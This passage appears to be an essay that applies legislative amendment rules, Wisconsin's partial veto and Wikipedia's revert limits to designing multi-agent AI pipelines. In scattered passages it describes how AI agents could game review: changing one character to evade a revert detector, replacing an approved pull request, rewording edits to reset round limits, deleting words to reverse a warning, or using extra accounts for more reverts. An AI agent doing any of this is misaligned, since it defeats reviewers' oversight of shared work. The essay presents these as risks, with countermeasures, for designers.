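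Under a closed rule, members vote on a proposal as it stands. The software picks one agent at random to propose a division of the words, and the three vote immediately. If the proposal fails, the software picks a proposer at random again. If the agents lose nothing by delay, all three have the same prospects before each draw, so each can expect 300 words on average. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers 300 words to one agent and nothing to the other, and keeps 600, or two thirds of the total.

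Delay usually has a cost, which makes a partner cheaper. Let δ be the fraction of the value that remains after one round of delay, and let n be the number of members. The share that the proposer keeps, as Baron and Ferejohn found, is

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

With three agents and δ = 0.5, the proposer keeps 750 words, gives its partner 150 and leaves the third agent with nothing.

Under an open rule, members may amend a proposal before the final vote. Here the software picks one of the other two agents at random after each proposal. That agent can endorse the proposal, which forces a final vote, or replace it with a proposal of its own. The proposer has to offer more than under a closed rule, because the chosen agent will amend the proposal if it can get more by doing so.

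To find out how much, suppose again that delay costs nothing, and let V be the number of words an agent can expect on average when its own proposal is on the table. The partner could amend and expect V, so the proposer must offer it V and can keep 900 − V. Half the time, the software picks the partner, who endorses the proposal, and it passes. The other half, it picks the agent who was offered nothing. That agent puts forward a proposal of its own, and the first proposer becomes one of two agents who together expect the remaining 900 − V. This gives

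V = ½(900 − V) + ½ × ½(900 − V) = ¾(900 − V),

so V is about 386. The proposer keeps about 514 words when its proposal passes, or four sevenths of the total instead of two thirds. Its average before anyone responds is only 386, down from 600 under the closed rule.

The same reasoning explains the delay. A proposer could avoid amendments by satisfying both of the other agents, but when agents lose nothing by waiting, it would have to give up too many words. It therefore satisfies only one and accepts a 50% chance that the other gets to amend. On average, the group goes through one amendment before it agrees. If agents lose enough by waiting, the proposer satisfies both. With δ = 0.5, it keeps 450 words and gives each of the others 225, and the proposal passes immediately. Proposals also pass immediately under the closed rule, but the division is far less equal, at 750, 150 and 0 words.

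### Open and closed rules in the laboratory

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) tested these predictions with students from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Groups of five divided $25 by majority vote. A die roll determined the proposer, and the money shrank by a fifth after each round without agreement. Four groups used a closed rule and four an open rule, mostly for 15 divisions each. Members received new identification numbers before each division, so they could not easily reward or punish anyone for earlier behaviour. The experimenters paid them for four divisions chosen at random.

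| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |
| Average share of a successful proposer | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Proposals giving the two worst-off members $2 or less between them (last five divisions) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |

As predicted, the open rule caused more delay and made proposers less greedy. But the predicted sizes of these effects were far off, mainly because the students would not accept small shares. In theory, a partner should settle for $4 under the closed rule. The students always voted against first-round offers below $4 and almost always accepted $5 or more, which is an equal share of $25.

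Under both rules, proposers began with fairly equal divisions. Under the closed rule, they gradually learned that they could give two members nothing and still win, because the other members had little objection as long as their own shares were large enough. Under the open rule, a member left with nothing might be the next to amend the proposal. In all 35 cases where a first-round proposal gave a student less than $4, that student chose to amend it. Proposers who gave everyone at least $4 therefore did better, earning $6.14 on average. They would have earned about $5.03 if they had left out two members and asked for as much as the open-rule proposers who tried this.

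The students also became better at amending. In the first five divisions, 53% of amendments raised the shares of at least two members besides the amender, which is roughly what an amendment needs to win the vote. In the last five divisions, 84% did.

Frechette and colleagues then tested whether more practice would bring results under the closed rule closer to the theory. They ran 25 divisions with a sixth participant, a graduate student who secretly followed a fixed algorithm and made increasingly selfish proposals. In the last three divisions, proposers asked for an average of $12.05. The three proposals closest to the predicted division offered partners only $4 or $4.50, and all three failed. The graduate student proposed splits of $15, $5 and $5 three times, and they passed each time, but no other student ever proposed one.

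The researchers note that students may be less sophisticated than politicians, and that the money at stake was trivial compared with a real budget. For AI agents, the students' sense of a fair share may matter more, since it was the main thing that kept closed-rule proposers from taking two thirds of the money. Agents trained only to increase their own share might accept $4, and a closed rule could then produce divisions much closer to those the theory predicts. Agents that imitate people might behave more like the students. The experiment gives a designer good reason to expect that an open rule will protect members whom a proposer would otherwise ignore, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much.

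### Why open rules get slower as groups grow

Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found that Baron and Ferejohn's original model underestimates delay in larger groups because it assumes that anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also be willing to endorse it. A member who would prefer to amend a proposal might still vote for it once somebody else has endorsed it, since rejecting it would mean starting again.

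A proposer must offer a larger share to win an endorsement than to win a vote. An endorser gives up the chance to make a proposal, so the offer has to be worth at least as much as that chance. A member who only has to vote yes compares the offer with the average share they would expect if the proposal failed and bargaining started over, which is worth less. When members are patient, the proposer therefore offers a few members enough to endorse the proposal and gives smaller shares to enough others to complete a majority. In groups of nine or more where delay barely reduces the value of a share, the number of endorsers is close to the square root of the group's size.

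In a group of 51, only 7 of the other 50 members would endorse a typical proposal, instead of the 25 that Baron and Ferejohn predicted. Members therefore offer amendments to most proposals, and agreement takes about six extra rounds on average instead of one extra round. The results below are for that group, with payoffs as a percentage of the original budget.

| Value left after a round of delay | Rule | First proposer's expected payoff | Each other member's expected payoff | Expected rounds of delay |
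|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Closed | 75.5% | 0.49% | 0 |
| Half | Open | 9.6% | 0.47% | 4 |
| Almost all | Closed | 51.0% | 0.98% | 0 |
| Almost all | Open | 5.4% | 1.89% | 6.1 |

If delay hardly reduces the value at stake, the open rule nearly doubles an ordinary member's expected payoff. If each round halves the value, delays destroy two thirds of it on average, and even ordinary members, whom the open rule is meant to help, would do slightly better under the closed rule. These figures come from one tractable class of strategies, and Britz and Gersbach do not rule out other stable patterns of behaviour.

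They suggest letting a small committee that represents the whole group amend a proposal freely, then having everyone vote on the result without amendments. In a pipeline with 51 agents, five could edit the summary under an open rule, and the other 46 could only approve or reject it. This would keep most of the equality of an open rule and avoid most of the delay, provided that the five represent the others. If the designer picks five agents that all want more words for the same topic, the closed vote will let them give that topic most of the summary.

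### Why a group might give up its right to amend

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, members already know everything relevant, and a closed rule mainly benefits the proposer. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) gives a reason the rest of the group might want one too. Investigating a question takes effort, and a committee may not bother if everyone else can use its findings and rewrite its proposal.

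In a simplified version of their argument, a town must build a flood wall, and the right height is either 7 or 13 metres, with equal probability. The council wants exactly the right height. The engineers on its standing committee, who are more cautious, want one metre more. Each side's dissatisfaction is the squared difference between the height it wants and the height it gets. Only the engineers can carry out a survey to find the right height.

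Without a survey, the council builds the wall 10 metres high. That is always 3 metres off the right height, so the council's loss is 9. The engineers are 2 metres from the height they want if the right height is 7, and 4 metres from it if the right height is 13, so their average loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

Under an open rule, the engineers do the survey and report the result, and the council amends their proposal to exactly the right height. This is one metre lower than the engineers want, so their loss is 1. The survey reduces their loss by 9, so they will do it only if the effort is a loss to them of less than 9.

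Under a closed rule, the council must accept the engineers' proposal or build to the default height of 10 metres. The engineers propose one metre more than the right height. The council accepts, because one metre off is better than 3 metres off. The engineers get exactly what they want, so the survey is worth 10 to them.

If the survey costs the engineers 9.5, they will do it only under the closed rule, which cuts the council's loss from 9 to 1. By giving up its right to amend, the council gets a wall one metre too high instead of one built by guesswork. If the survey costs 5, the engineers will do it under either rule, and the council should keep its right to amend because it then gets a wall of exactly the right height.

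*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* concludes more generally that a legislature often restricts its own amendments out of self-interest. The argument requires some agreement about the goal. Suppose the engineers wanted 4 metres more than the right height. If the survey showed 7, they would want 11 metres. Under an open rule, they would still report 13, because a 13-metre wall would be closer to 11 than a 7-metre wall. The council could then learn nothing from their report.

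For AI agents, the survey could be a long test or a search through hundreds of files, which would use up some of the agent's computation budget. A research agent whose reward depends on the final text has less reason to spend that budget if other agents routinely overwrite its findings. Barring amendments restores the incentive, but the rest of the group can then only accept or reject the research agent's proposal. In the flood wall example, the closed rule works partly because the council can fall back on a known default, a 10-metre wall. If rejecting the proposal would leave the town with no wall, the council would accept almost any height, and the engineers could ask for much more than one extra metre.

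## What legislatures' amendment rules have produced in practice

Legislators have worked under amendment rules long enough to find ways around most of them, and have often changed the rules in response. Their records are therefore useful for finding loopholes. They are much less useful for judging how well a rule works, because legislatures choose their own rules and tend to tighten them after an abuse. A chamber may have adopted a strict rule because its members behaved badly, so comparing strict chambers with lenient ones doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

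### Keeping amendments on the subject

The US House uses its germaneness rule to spare members from voting on proposals they had no reason to expect and no time to study. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office, before such rules existed, an assembly could amend a bill to change its subject entirely. The rule also blocks changes that many people would consider improvements. The chair has ruled that members could not extend a bill against sex-based wage discrimination to cover race, or a bill admitting religious refugees to cover political refugees. However, an amendment to remove the fence around the Botanic Garden was germane to a bill on public places in the District of Columbia.

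The rule covers amendments but not the original bill, so whoever writes the bill can combine unrelated subjects. The Rules Committee, which proposes the terms of debate for a bill, can also propose terms under which an off-topic amendment takes effect automatically. Members then can't raise a point of order against the amendment, because it never comes before them separately.

A series of amendments can gradually carry a bill far from its subject, even if each one is germane when offered, because the chair compares each amendment with the bill as already amended. In 1978 the House was considering a bill on military aid to other countries. After one amendment broadened the bill to also cover economic relations, the chair allowed another that would lift sanctions on Rhodesia. To keep AI agents on topic, a designer should have the judge compare each edit with the original brief as well as the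 current draft.

The Senate requires amendments to be germane only in particular cases, such as budget resolutions and bills on which senators have already voted to limit debate. On general spending bills, senators vote on whether an amendment is germane, without debate or a ruling from the chair. A majority that wants an amendment can therefore declare it germane.

This freedom lets senators attach riders, which are provisions unrelated to the rest of the bill. Senators usually pick a bill that is likely to pass. For example, the Senate once added an extension of unemployment benefits to a House bill that exempted some ship equipment and repairs from import duty.

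A substitute amendment replaces some or all of a bill's text. In 2009 the Senate took a House bill on tax relief for military home buyers, deleted its text and inserted the health reform now known as the Affordable Care Act. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, and this one technically had. An AI agent could similarly replace the contents of a pull request after a reviewer has approved it, unless the software cancels the approval whenever the contents change.

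Until 1972, the House's rule against off-topic amendments did not apply to text from the Senate. Now a member can object to off-topic Senate text in a conference report, the compromise that negotiators from the two chambers bring back. If the chair agrees, the House debates the passage for up to 40 minutes and votes on whether to reject it. Rejecting it defeats the whole report, and the House then decides whether to send the rest back to the Senate as an amendment. A pipeline that checks each agent's edits but not the merged result has the same gap the House had before 1972, when it checked its own members' amendments but not the text merged from the two chambers' versions.

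Senate leaders have dealt with irrelevant amendments more bluntly, using a technique that also shuts out relevant ones. Only a limited number of amendments can be pending at once, and the majority leader, who has the right to speak first, can offer enough to fill every slot. Senators call this filling the amendment tree. The R Street Institute (2018) recounts that Democrats under Harry Reid argued that individual senators were abusing their rights by offering divisive, irrelevant amendments for electoral purposes. Republicans, then in the minority, campaigned against the technique in 2014 and blamed it for the Senate's inefficiency.

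It is hard to isolate the effect of germaneness rules by comparing the House and Senate, because the House has more than four times as many members and its majority can limit debate much more easily. Comparing the House with itself over time is also difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *The Holman Rule (House Rule XXI, Clause 2(b))* describes a provision that lets spending bills include certain cuts to federal jobs and pay. The House dropped one version of it for the Congresses that began in 2019 and 2021, then restored it unchanged in 2023. Democrats controlled the House in the first two of those Congresses and Republicans in the third, so any difference in the resulting bills could come from the rule or from the majority that chose it.

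### One subject per law

Forty-three US state constitutions have a single-subject rule, which limits a law to one main subject. Most apply it to legislation in general, so it restricts the original drafter as well as anyone who amends the bill. The rule is meant to stop legislators from hiding provisions, attaching riders or logrolling (trading votes to pass proposals that might each fail alone). Legislators can still trade votes across separate bills if they trust each other to keep the deal.

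The rule gives drafters a reason to describe the subject broadly. In 2023 Nebraska's legislature combined a ban on most abortions after 12 weeks with restrictions on gender-affirming care for minors in one law. The state supreme court upheld the law in 2024, reasoning that both parts concerned medical care. In 2004 Georgia voters approved an amendment that banned both same-sex marriage and civil unions. A judge ruled that these were separate questions, but the state supreme court reinstated the amendment in 2006.

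Courts don't always accept a broad description of a bill's subject. North Dakota's supreme court struck down a large budget bill in 2023 because it covered too many subjects. Legislators had to return for a special session, where they passed much of its content again as separate bills, so the ruling mainly changed how the provisions were packaged.

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses a more informative test for referendums, asking whether combining several questions would force voters to accept a part they oppose to get one they want. The parts must have a real connection and pursue the same goal, and an artificial or merely political link is not enough. The court nevertheless calls this requirement, known as unity of subject, a relative concept and gives the authorities wide discretion in applying it. A designer could similarly ask a reviewing agent whether anyone might reasonably want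 only half of an edit.

Discretion to judge relevance can be abused. In the US, critics have accused officials and judges of misusing single-subject rules to delay or strike down ballot initiatives, which would mean using a relevance check to judge the initiatives' merits. An AI reviewer might similarly find edits more relevant when it agrees with them. Designers could test for this by giving it pairs of edits on the same topic that argue for opposite conclusions.

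More than a dozen states exempt general spending bills from the rule, although the budget is where legislators have the most to trade.

### Editing by deletion in Wisconsin

Wisconsin has tried to control logrolling in its budgets by letting the governor delete parts of a spending bill before signing it. With an ordinary veto, a governor who objected to one project would have to reject the entire budget. Voters created this partial veto in 1930 as a check on the legislature's budget-making, according to CSG Midwest's *Extent of Wisconsin governors' veto authority again in hands of voters* (2026). The State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin says the partial veto was also supposed to encourage restraint in spending.

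Governors have expanded what a law does by deleting text from it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025) describes a 1976 case in which a governor's deletions turned optional local referendums on tax increases into compulsory ones. In a 1978 case, a bill let taxpayers give one dollar of their own money to a campaign fund, and the governor's deletions let them make the state pay the dollar instead.

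The court upheld both vetoes. Its precedents require the remaining text to be a "complete, entire, and workable law" and to be germane to the original bill. A veto can meet both requirements even if the legislature would not have passed what is left.

Wisconsin's voters have since banned particular ways of deleting text. Two invented rules for AI agents illustrate the bans: "Agents can delete logs after 30 days. Agents cannot delete test results."

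| What the editor deletes | What the text then permits | Status of this technique in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| The letters "not" in "cannot" | Agents can delete test results. | Banned in 1990 |
| Everything between the first "delete" and "test results" | Agents can delete test results. | Banned in 2008 |
| The digit "3" in "30" | Agents can delete logs after 0 days. | Allowed |
| The words "after 30 days" | Agents can delete logs. | Allowed |

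The 1990 amendment stops governors from deleting letters to create a new word, which Newsday and others call the "Vanna White" veto, after the game-show host who reveals letters. The 2008 amendment stops them from joining parts of two or more sentences into a new one. As the table shows, an editor could have used either method to produce the same permission to delete test results, so banning only the first would not have protected the results.

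Governors could still delete individual digits. Scott Walker, a Republican, turned a one-year moratorium on certain school referendums into one lasting 1,000 years by deleting "1, 2" from "December 31, 2018", which left "December 3018".

In 2023 Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, used deletions to restore long-term growth in school funding that legislators had removed. Wisconsin limits how much revenue its school districts can raise per pupil. Evers had proposed raising the limit by $350 in the first year and $650 in the second, with later increases linked to inflation. The legislature instead passed increases of $325 in each of two years and nothing afterwards. Among other cuts, Evers deleted "20" and the dash from "2024–25", leaving "2425", so that the limit would rise by $325 every year until 2425. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to vote,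 so the change became law.

Two taxpayers challenged the veto, arguing that the constitution lets a governor approve only "part" of a bill and that 402 years can't be part of two years. They had some support from an earlier ruling, which let a governor cross out $350,000 and write in $250,000 because the smaller sum was part of the larger. The court upheld the veto by four votes to three in April 2025. Three of the justices in the majority confined the earlier ruling's reasoning to sums of money. The fourth, Rebecca Dallet, thought that a governor has approved part of a bill if the deletions leave a workable law.

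The taxpayers also argued that making a new number out of digits was the same as making a new word out of letters. The majority replied that the 1990 ban mentions only words and letters, not digits. It also found the veto germane, since both versions concerned school funding and only the duration had changed. Brian Hagedorn wrote in dissent that the court was treating bills as "a set of alphanumeric ingredients". Everyone agreed that the veto satisfied the tests in the court's earlier cases, so the dispute was largely about whether those tests still served the constitution's purpose.

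The majority said legislators could respond by changing the funding in a later budget, putting policies in separate bills that the partial veto doesn't reach, drafting spending bills with the veto in mind, or asking voters to change the constitution. Legislators chose the last option and proposed an amendment that bars governors from using the partial veto to create or increase a tax or fee. Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin voters to decide on a constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that it passed the state senate by 18 votes to 15 and the assembly by 54 to 41. Voters approved it in November 2026 with 51% of the vote, according to Redman's *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments* (2026).

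Unlike the earlier bans, which covered specific techniques, this one covers a result, so a governor can no longer raise a tax by finding a new way to delete. Walker's 1,000-year moratorium would apparently still be legal, because it created no tax or fee. The new ban also requires someone to judge what a deletion does, whereas software could enforce much of the older bans by checking for new words and joined sentences. A Republican legislature proposed the new ban to limit a Democratic governor, so it reflects a struggle for power as well as an attempt to fix a faulty rule.

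Legislators also circulated a more thorough fix, which would let a governor veto only whole sections of a bill or reduce sums of money. Suppose a bill has ten sections of 30 words each. An editor who can delete any words has 2^300 combinations of deletions to choose from, or about 2 × 10^90. Most produce nonsense, but the editor needs only one that reads well and serves the editor's purpose. An editor who can delete only whole sections has 2^10 combinations, or 1,024, and a reviewer can predict most of their effects. But this editor can't remove one bad clause without losing the rest of its section.

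This matters for AI agents because an agent that can only delete words when shortening shared notes can still reverse their meaning. For example, it could cut "The dam is not safe until engineers seal the cracks" to "The dam is safe". Letting it delete only whole sentences or paragraphs would prevent that change, but it could still remove the entire warning, so someone would have to check what is missing.

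### Rounds that allow fewer and fewer changes

Some legislatures help members finalize a text by narrowing what they can change as it goes back and forth. Under the European Union's ordinary procedure, the European Parliament can amend a proposal freely at first reading. If the Council, which represents national governments, then adopts a different version, Parliament has three months, or four with an extension, for a second reading. At that reading, members may propose only amendments that restore Parliament's earlier position, offer the Council a compromise, change passages that are new since the first reading, or respond to a new fact or legal situation. Parliament's president decides which amendments qualify. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including those absent, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

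If the European Parliament and the Council still disagree, a conciliation committee has six weeks, or eight with an extension, to negotiate a joint text. They can then accept or reject that text but not amend it. Unlike the committees in McKelvey's theorem, which could keep amending forever, they must eventually agree on a law or abandon it.

Negotiators responded by doing more of their bargaining before the second reading, when the limits take effect. Representatives of Parliament, the Council and the European Commission meet privately in meetings called trilogues and agree on a text that can pass at first reading. Roughly three in ten laws under this procedure passed at first reading between 1999 and 2004, compared with almost nine in ten between 2014 and 2019, when none went to conciliation. The second-reading limits only partly explain this change. In 1999 Parliament and the Council gained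 the power to finish at first reading, and the EU's later enlargement made public bargaining among all its members harder.

Parliament later tightened control over its negotiators. A committee must approve a mandate before talks begin, and other members can challenge that decision in the full chamber. The talks still take place in private. If a pipeline restricts late edits, its agents may likewise settle the important questions in early messages that no reviewer reads. A designer would therefore need to log those messages as well as the edits.

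In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons and the House of Lords exchange a bill until they agree on every word. After the first exchange, they normally consider only the points still in dispute and any changes that follow from them. The bill falls if one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it, with neither offering an alternative. This threat pushes both sides to compromise, but it also encourages a House that wants to continue the argument without killing the bill to offer a slightly reworded amendment. In 2025, for example, the Lords repeatedly sent back new versions of an amendment on AI companies' use of copyrighted work before giving way in June.

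The Commons also learned to group several disputed amendments into a package, so that a concession on one could keep the whole package under consideration. The rule on the number of rounds then needed a germaneness rule to support it, so the Lords agreed to consider packages only when they concern a single issue or closely related ones.

AI agents could use the same tactic if software counts rounds separately for each edit and treats a reworded edit as new. Matching edits by the passage they change would make this harder. The European exception for new facts is also worth copying, because without it an agent that discovers an error after the final round could not correct the text.

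### Amendments that sink the bill

An amendment that appears to improve a bill can also cause it to fail. Political scientists call it a killer amendment if a majority would have passed the original bill, but a majority adds the amendment and a majority then rejects the amended bill. This requires a majority cycle, like the one in the spending example, in which most members prefer the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended bill.

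The best-known case is the 1956 bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings that segregated schools were unconstitutional. The House adopted the amendment 225 to 192, then defeated the bill 224 to 194. In the usual account, southern Democrats would have supported the original bill but turned against the amended one. Northern Democrats wanted the bill but were unwilling to vote against desegregation. Republicans who opposed federal aid to schools could vote for the amendment and then against the bill.

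The House never voted on the bill without the amendment, so scholars have argued about whether it would have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* cites later research on party leaders' private counts of expected votes, which found that enough southern Democrats had said they supported or leaned towards the original bill for it to pass easily. This is strong evidence that the amendment made the difference, although members can change their minds between a private count and a public vote. Powell amendments did not always defeat the bills they were attached to. In May 1960 the House adopted another one to a school bill, by 218 to 181 according to Voteview's roll-call record, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*, and went on to pass the bill.

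Amendments that cause a bill's defeat are rare. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) examined 76 amendments from two Congresses in the 1990s that people had described as killer amendments. Wilkerson could not trace any bill's defeat to them, and clear signs of strategic voting were extremely rare.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched a longer period, from 1953 to 2004. They found 134 measures that the House had defeated in a recorded final vote, 26 of them after adopting at least one amendment by recorded vote. To narrow these down, they compared the coalitions in the two votes. If members divided in much the same way both times, the amendment had probably just made the bill stronger or weaker. A killer amendment should bring in a second issue that splits the bill's supporters. This comparison left eight measures, and press reports and records of debate reduced the number to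 at most five, including the 1956 school bill.

Another of the five was a 1983 spending bill. The House added a ban on using federal employees' health benefits to pay for abortions unless the mother's life was in danger. Some liberal Democrats who would have supported the original bill then voted against it, and it failed. The amendment's supporters may have cared more about restricting abortion than about defeating the bill. An amendment can therefore cause a shared text to be rejected even if the person who proposed it sincerely wanted the change.

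Killer amendments seldom succeed, and the usual explanation is that members recognize them in advance. A supporter of the bill can vote against an amendment they like in order to save the rest. This is harder when the amendment concerns an issue voters care about and easily understand, because the member then has to explain a vote that looks wrong. Race was the issue in all five historical cases that researchers had identified before Finocchiaro and Jenkins's search.

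The counts probably understate the effect of killer amendments. Leaders who expect one may never schedule the bill, or may make a deal with the amendment's sponsor beforehand, and neither leaves a recorded vote. All the cases that Finocchiaro and Jenkins judged to be likely killer amendments date from before the mid-1980s, after which House leaders took tighter control of which amendments members could offer. Those limits may have prevented later killer amendments. But leaders also used the limits for many other purposes, and the parties were changing at the same time, so it isn't possible to isolate the limits' effect from the vote records.

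AI agents don't face voters, but a designer can put the same pressure on them by scoring each decision separately. Suppose a reviewing agent is rewarded for accepting any edit that improves a report, and another agent proposes a correct but very long technical appendix. The reviewer accepts it, and the final reader then rejects the whole report as too long. A reviewer scored on whether the finished report succeeds would have a reason to turn the appendix down.

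## What Wikipedia shows about limits on reverting and editing

Most Wikipedia edits take effect immediately, without the majority vote that an amendment needs in a legislature, and anyone who objects can undo them. Several of Wikipedia's rules therefore limit how often editors may undo each other's work, or who may edit a disputed article. The software saves every version of every article, so researchers can count the fights between editors, but it is much harder to find out how many fights a rule prevented.

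### Finding edit wars in the record

To find reverts, a program computes a short fingerprint of each version's text. If version 12 of an article has the same fingerprint as version 9, whoever saved version 12 undid everything in between. *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to the English edition as it stood in January 2010. The method finds only exact restorations, so if an editor restores an old paragraph and also moves a comma, the fingerprint is new and the program misses the revert. An AI agent could evade such a detector by changing one character.

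A count of reverts is also a poor measure of conflict, because editors revert vandalism all the time. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, found 1,754 reverts in the history of the article on Benjamin Franklin, which developed peacefully, but only 1,155 in the history of the bitterly disputed "Israel and the apartheid analogy".

An earlier study by Kittur and colleagues, *He Says, She Says* (2007), counted how often each pair of editors had reverted each other. It checked its measures of conflict against the tags that editors use to mark an article as disputed. But editors don't tag every serious dispute, and Sumi and colleagues give the articles on Gdańsk and euthanasia as examples.

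Their own measure, M, counts only pairs of editors who have each reverted the other. For each pair, it takes the number of edits that the less active of the two has made to the article. It leaves out the pair with the highest number, adds up the rest and multiplies the sum by E, the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts:

M = E × Σ min(edits by one editor, edits by the other).

Vandals add little to this score, M, because experienced users usually get them banned before they have made many edits. Suppose four editors have made 200, 150, 100 and 2 edits to an article. The first and second have reverted each other, as have the second and third, and the third and fourth. Each pair counts for the smaller of its two edit counts, so the pairs count for 150, 100 and 2. Leaving out the largest gives 102, and multiplying by the number of editors gives an M of 408. If only the first two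 had reverted each other, M would be zero, however long they continued. The measure was designed for crowds, so it would miss an edit war between two AI agents.

To test M, Sumi and colleagues read random samples of 30 articles at different scores. They judged 27% of the articles controversial at a score of 50, 60% at 1,000 and 97% at 5,600. From these samples they estimated that about 24,000 of the English edition's 3 million articles were controversial, or less than 1%. Wikipedia looks much more hostile in studies of heavily edited articles.

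A few of the controversial articles account for the worst fighting. Yasseri and colleagues found about 12,000 articles with a score above 1,000, but fewer than 100 above a million. They also concluded that a small number of editors do most of the fighting. These figures are more than 15 years old, and Wikipedia's rules and editors have changed since. Even so, a designer should probably look at each shared file separately, because an average over a thousand files could hide two agents fighting over one.

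### Three reverts a day

Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, an editor may not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Partial reverts and reverts of different passages all count, so an editor who undoes one paragraph twice and another paragraph twice has broken the rule, as Wikipedia's *Tip of the day/July 8* explains. Some reverts, such as those that remove vandalism, are exempt. On certain contentious topics, the limit is one revert.

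On its own, a limit on reverts favours whoever makes the change. Suppose Ana adds a new sentence, which isn't a revert, and Ben removes it. Ana restores it, and they continue until each has made three reverts. Ben has none left, so Ana's sentence stays until the next day. A one-revert rule gives the same result sooner. But if Carla joins Ben, they have six reverts between them to Ana's three, so the larger side wins and the sentence is removed.

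Wikipedia doesn't rely only on its limit of three reverts in 24 hours to stop edit warring. An editor who waits out the 24 hours and then makes a fourth revert has usually still broken the policy, and administrators can block someone for edit warring who never came close to the limit. Wikipedia's tip of the day calls the rule "an electric fence, not an entitlement". Editors who take turns reverting to stay under the limit can also face sanctions, although it is hard to tell a coordinated team from several people who happen to agree. The limit applies to each person, not each account, so opening a second account doesn't allow three more reverts, but enforcing this depends on someone noticing the connection.

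A developer can open more accounts for AI agents far more easily than a human editor can recruit friends. One remedy would be to give all agents that work for the same person one shared allowance. Another would be to count all reverts of a passage, whoever makes them, and have software restore the version from before the dispute once the count reaches three. Having more agents would then give no advantage, but a single agent could block any change by reverting it three times.

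The effect of the three-revert rule is hard to estimate. Sumi, Yasseri and their colleagues took their measurements from a Wikipedia that already had the rule, so the results don't show how many edit wars there would have been without it. The rule covers every article, so there is no comparison group. The one-revert rule covers only some topics, but comparing them with the rest wouldn't isolate the rule's effect, because editors chose topics that people were already fighting over.

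The timing of conflict gives some indirect support for a daily limit. Yasseri and colleagues found that mutual reverts come in more pronounced bursts on controversial articles than on peaceful ones. A daily limit can interrupt a burst, but it doesn't stop two editors from each reverting once a week for a year, which is one reason the policy defines edit warring more broadly than the rule does.

### Protecting pages

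Administrators can also protect a page, which prevents some or all editors from changing it. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) studies a strict form of protection that lets only editors with more than 500 edits and at least 30 days on the site change a page. English Wikipedia applied it to every article about the war between Russia and Ukraine, as it had done for only four other topics.

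Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 editors who worked on these articles, and they agreed that protection had reduced disruption but not ended it. People with new accounts, from both sides of the war, filled the discussion pages with complaints and personal attacks. Some experienced editors passed the threshold and did more damage than the newcomers, for example by misapplying Wikipedia's policies to make one side look better. The experience measured by an edit count also helps people who want to abuse the rules.

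All 13 interviewees had made at least 10,000 edits, so they benefited from less disruption and lost nothing from the protection. People who wanted to correct something but couldn't edit might have judged the protection differently. Kurek and colleagues also cite Dammak and Lemmerich, who found that reverts on articles about the war rose after the invasion and returned to normal within two weeks. Dammak and Lemmerich suspected that the editing restrictions helped, but growing agreement about what the articles should contain may also have helped.

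Better evidence on the harm from shutting people out comes from outside Wikipedia. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw compared 136 smaller wikis before and after they stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. The change kept out a large share of the bad edits, but most of the contributions the wikis lost were good. Requiring 500 edits is a much higher barrier than requiring an account, so strict protection could shut out even more good work. Wikipedia can tolerate that loss better on a few articles than across the whole site.

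People can also game the threshold by making hundreds of trivial edits, which Wikipedia treats as grounds for revoking access. An AI agent can easily make 500 edits. The 30-day requirement is harder to get around because extra computation doesn't shorten the wait, but a developer could still create accounts in advance.

### Requested edits and trivial edits

Wikipedia asks people with a conflict of interest, such as a company's employees, to propose changes on an article's discussion page instead of making them. A volunteer with no connection to the subject then decides whether to accept the changes. This works only if someone has time to read the proposals, as was also true for the AI agents that could only comment in the study by Lehmann and colleagues.

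The easiest way around this rule is to hide the conflict of interest. In 2015, administrators on English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts that they had linked to undisclosed paid editing. Hidden conflicts also make the rule's effect hard to measure, because researchers can count the requests from people who disclose a conflict but not the edits by people who hide one, for whom the rule matters most. In an AI pipeline, the designer usually knows which agent works for whom, so software can impose the restriction without relying on disclosure.

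Wikipedia normally prohibits bots from making purely cosmetic edits, such as removing extra spaces from an article's source text when readers will see no difference. Each such edit adds a line to the article's history and may alert everyone who watches the page. One such edit is a negligible nuisance, but a bot can make 100,000 of them, and a harmful edit is easier to miss among them.

A bot may still make cosmetic changes as part of a more substantial edit. An operator can exploit this by adding a barely useful change to justify the cosmetic ones, so people have to judge what counts as substantial. The rule also conflicts with edit limits, since an agent that splits its work to stay under a limit creates the clutter that the rule is meant to prevent.

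### What editors do after a revert

The case for limiting reverts depends on reverts doing some harm. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) found that Wikipedia editors did less work after someone reverted them, but that the work was better, as measured by how well their words survived later revisions by other people. The study concluded that Wikipedia gained more good work from this improvement than it lost when editors left.

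The main exception was new editors reverted by much more experienced ones. These reverts did the most damage, and they fit a common pattern that Yasseri (2025) calls "serial attacks" in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*. In a serial attack, one editor repeatedly reverts another in quick succession, and the attacker is often the more experienced of the two. Editors who revert each other back and forth tend to have similar experience.

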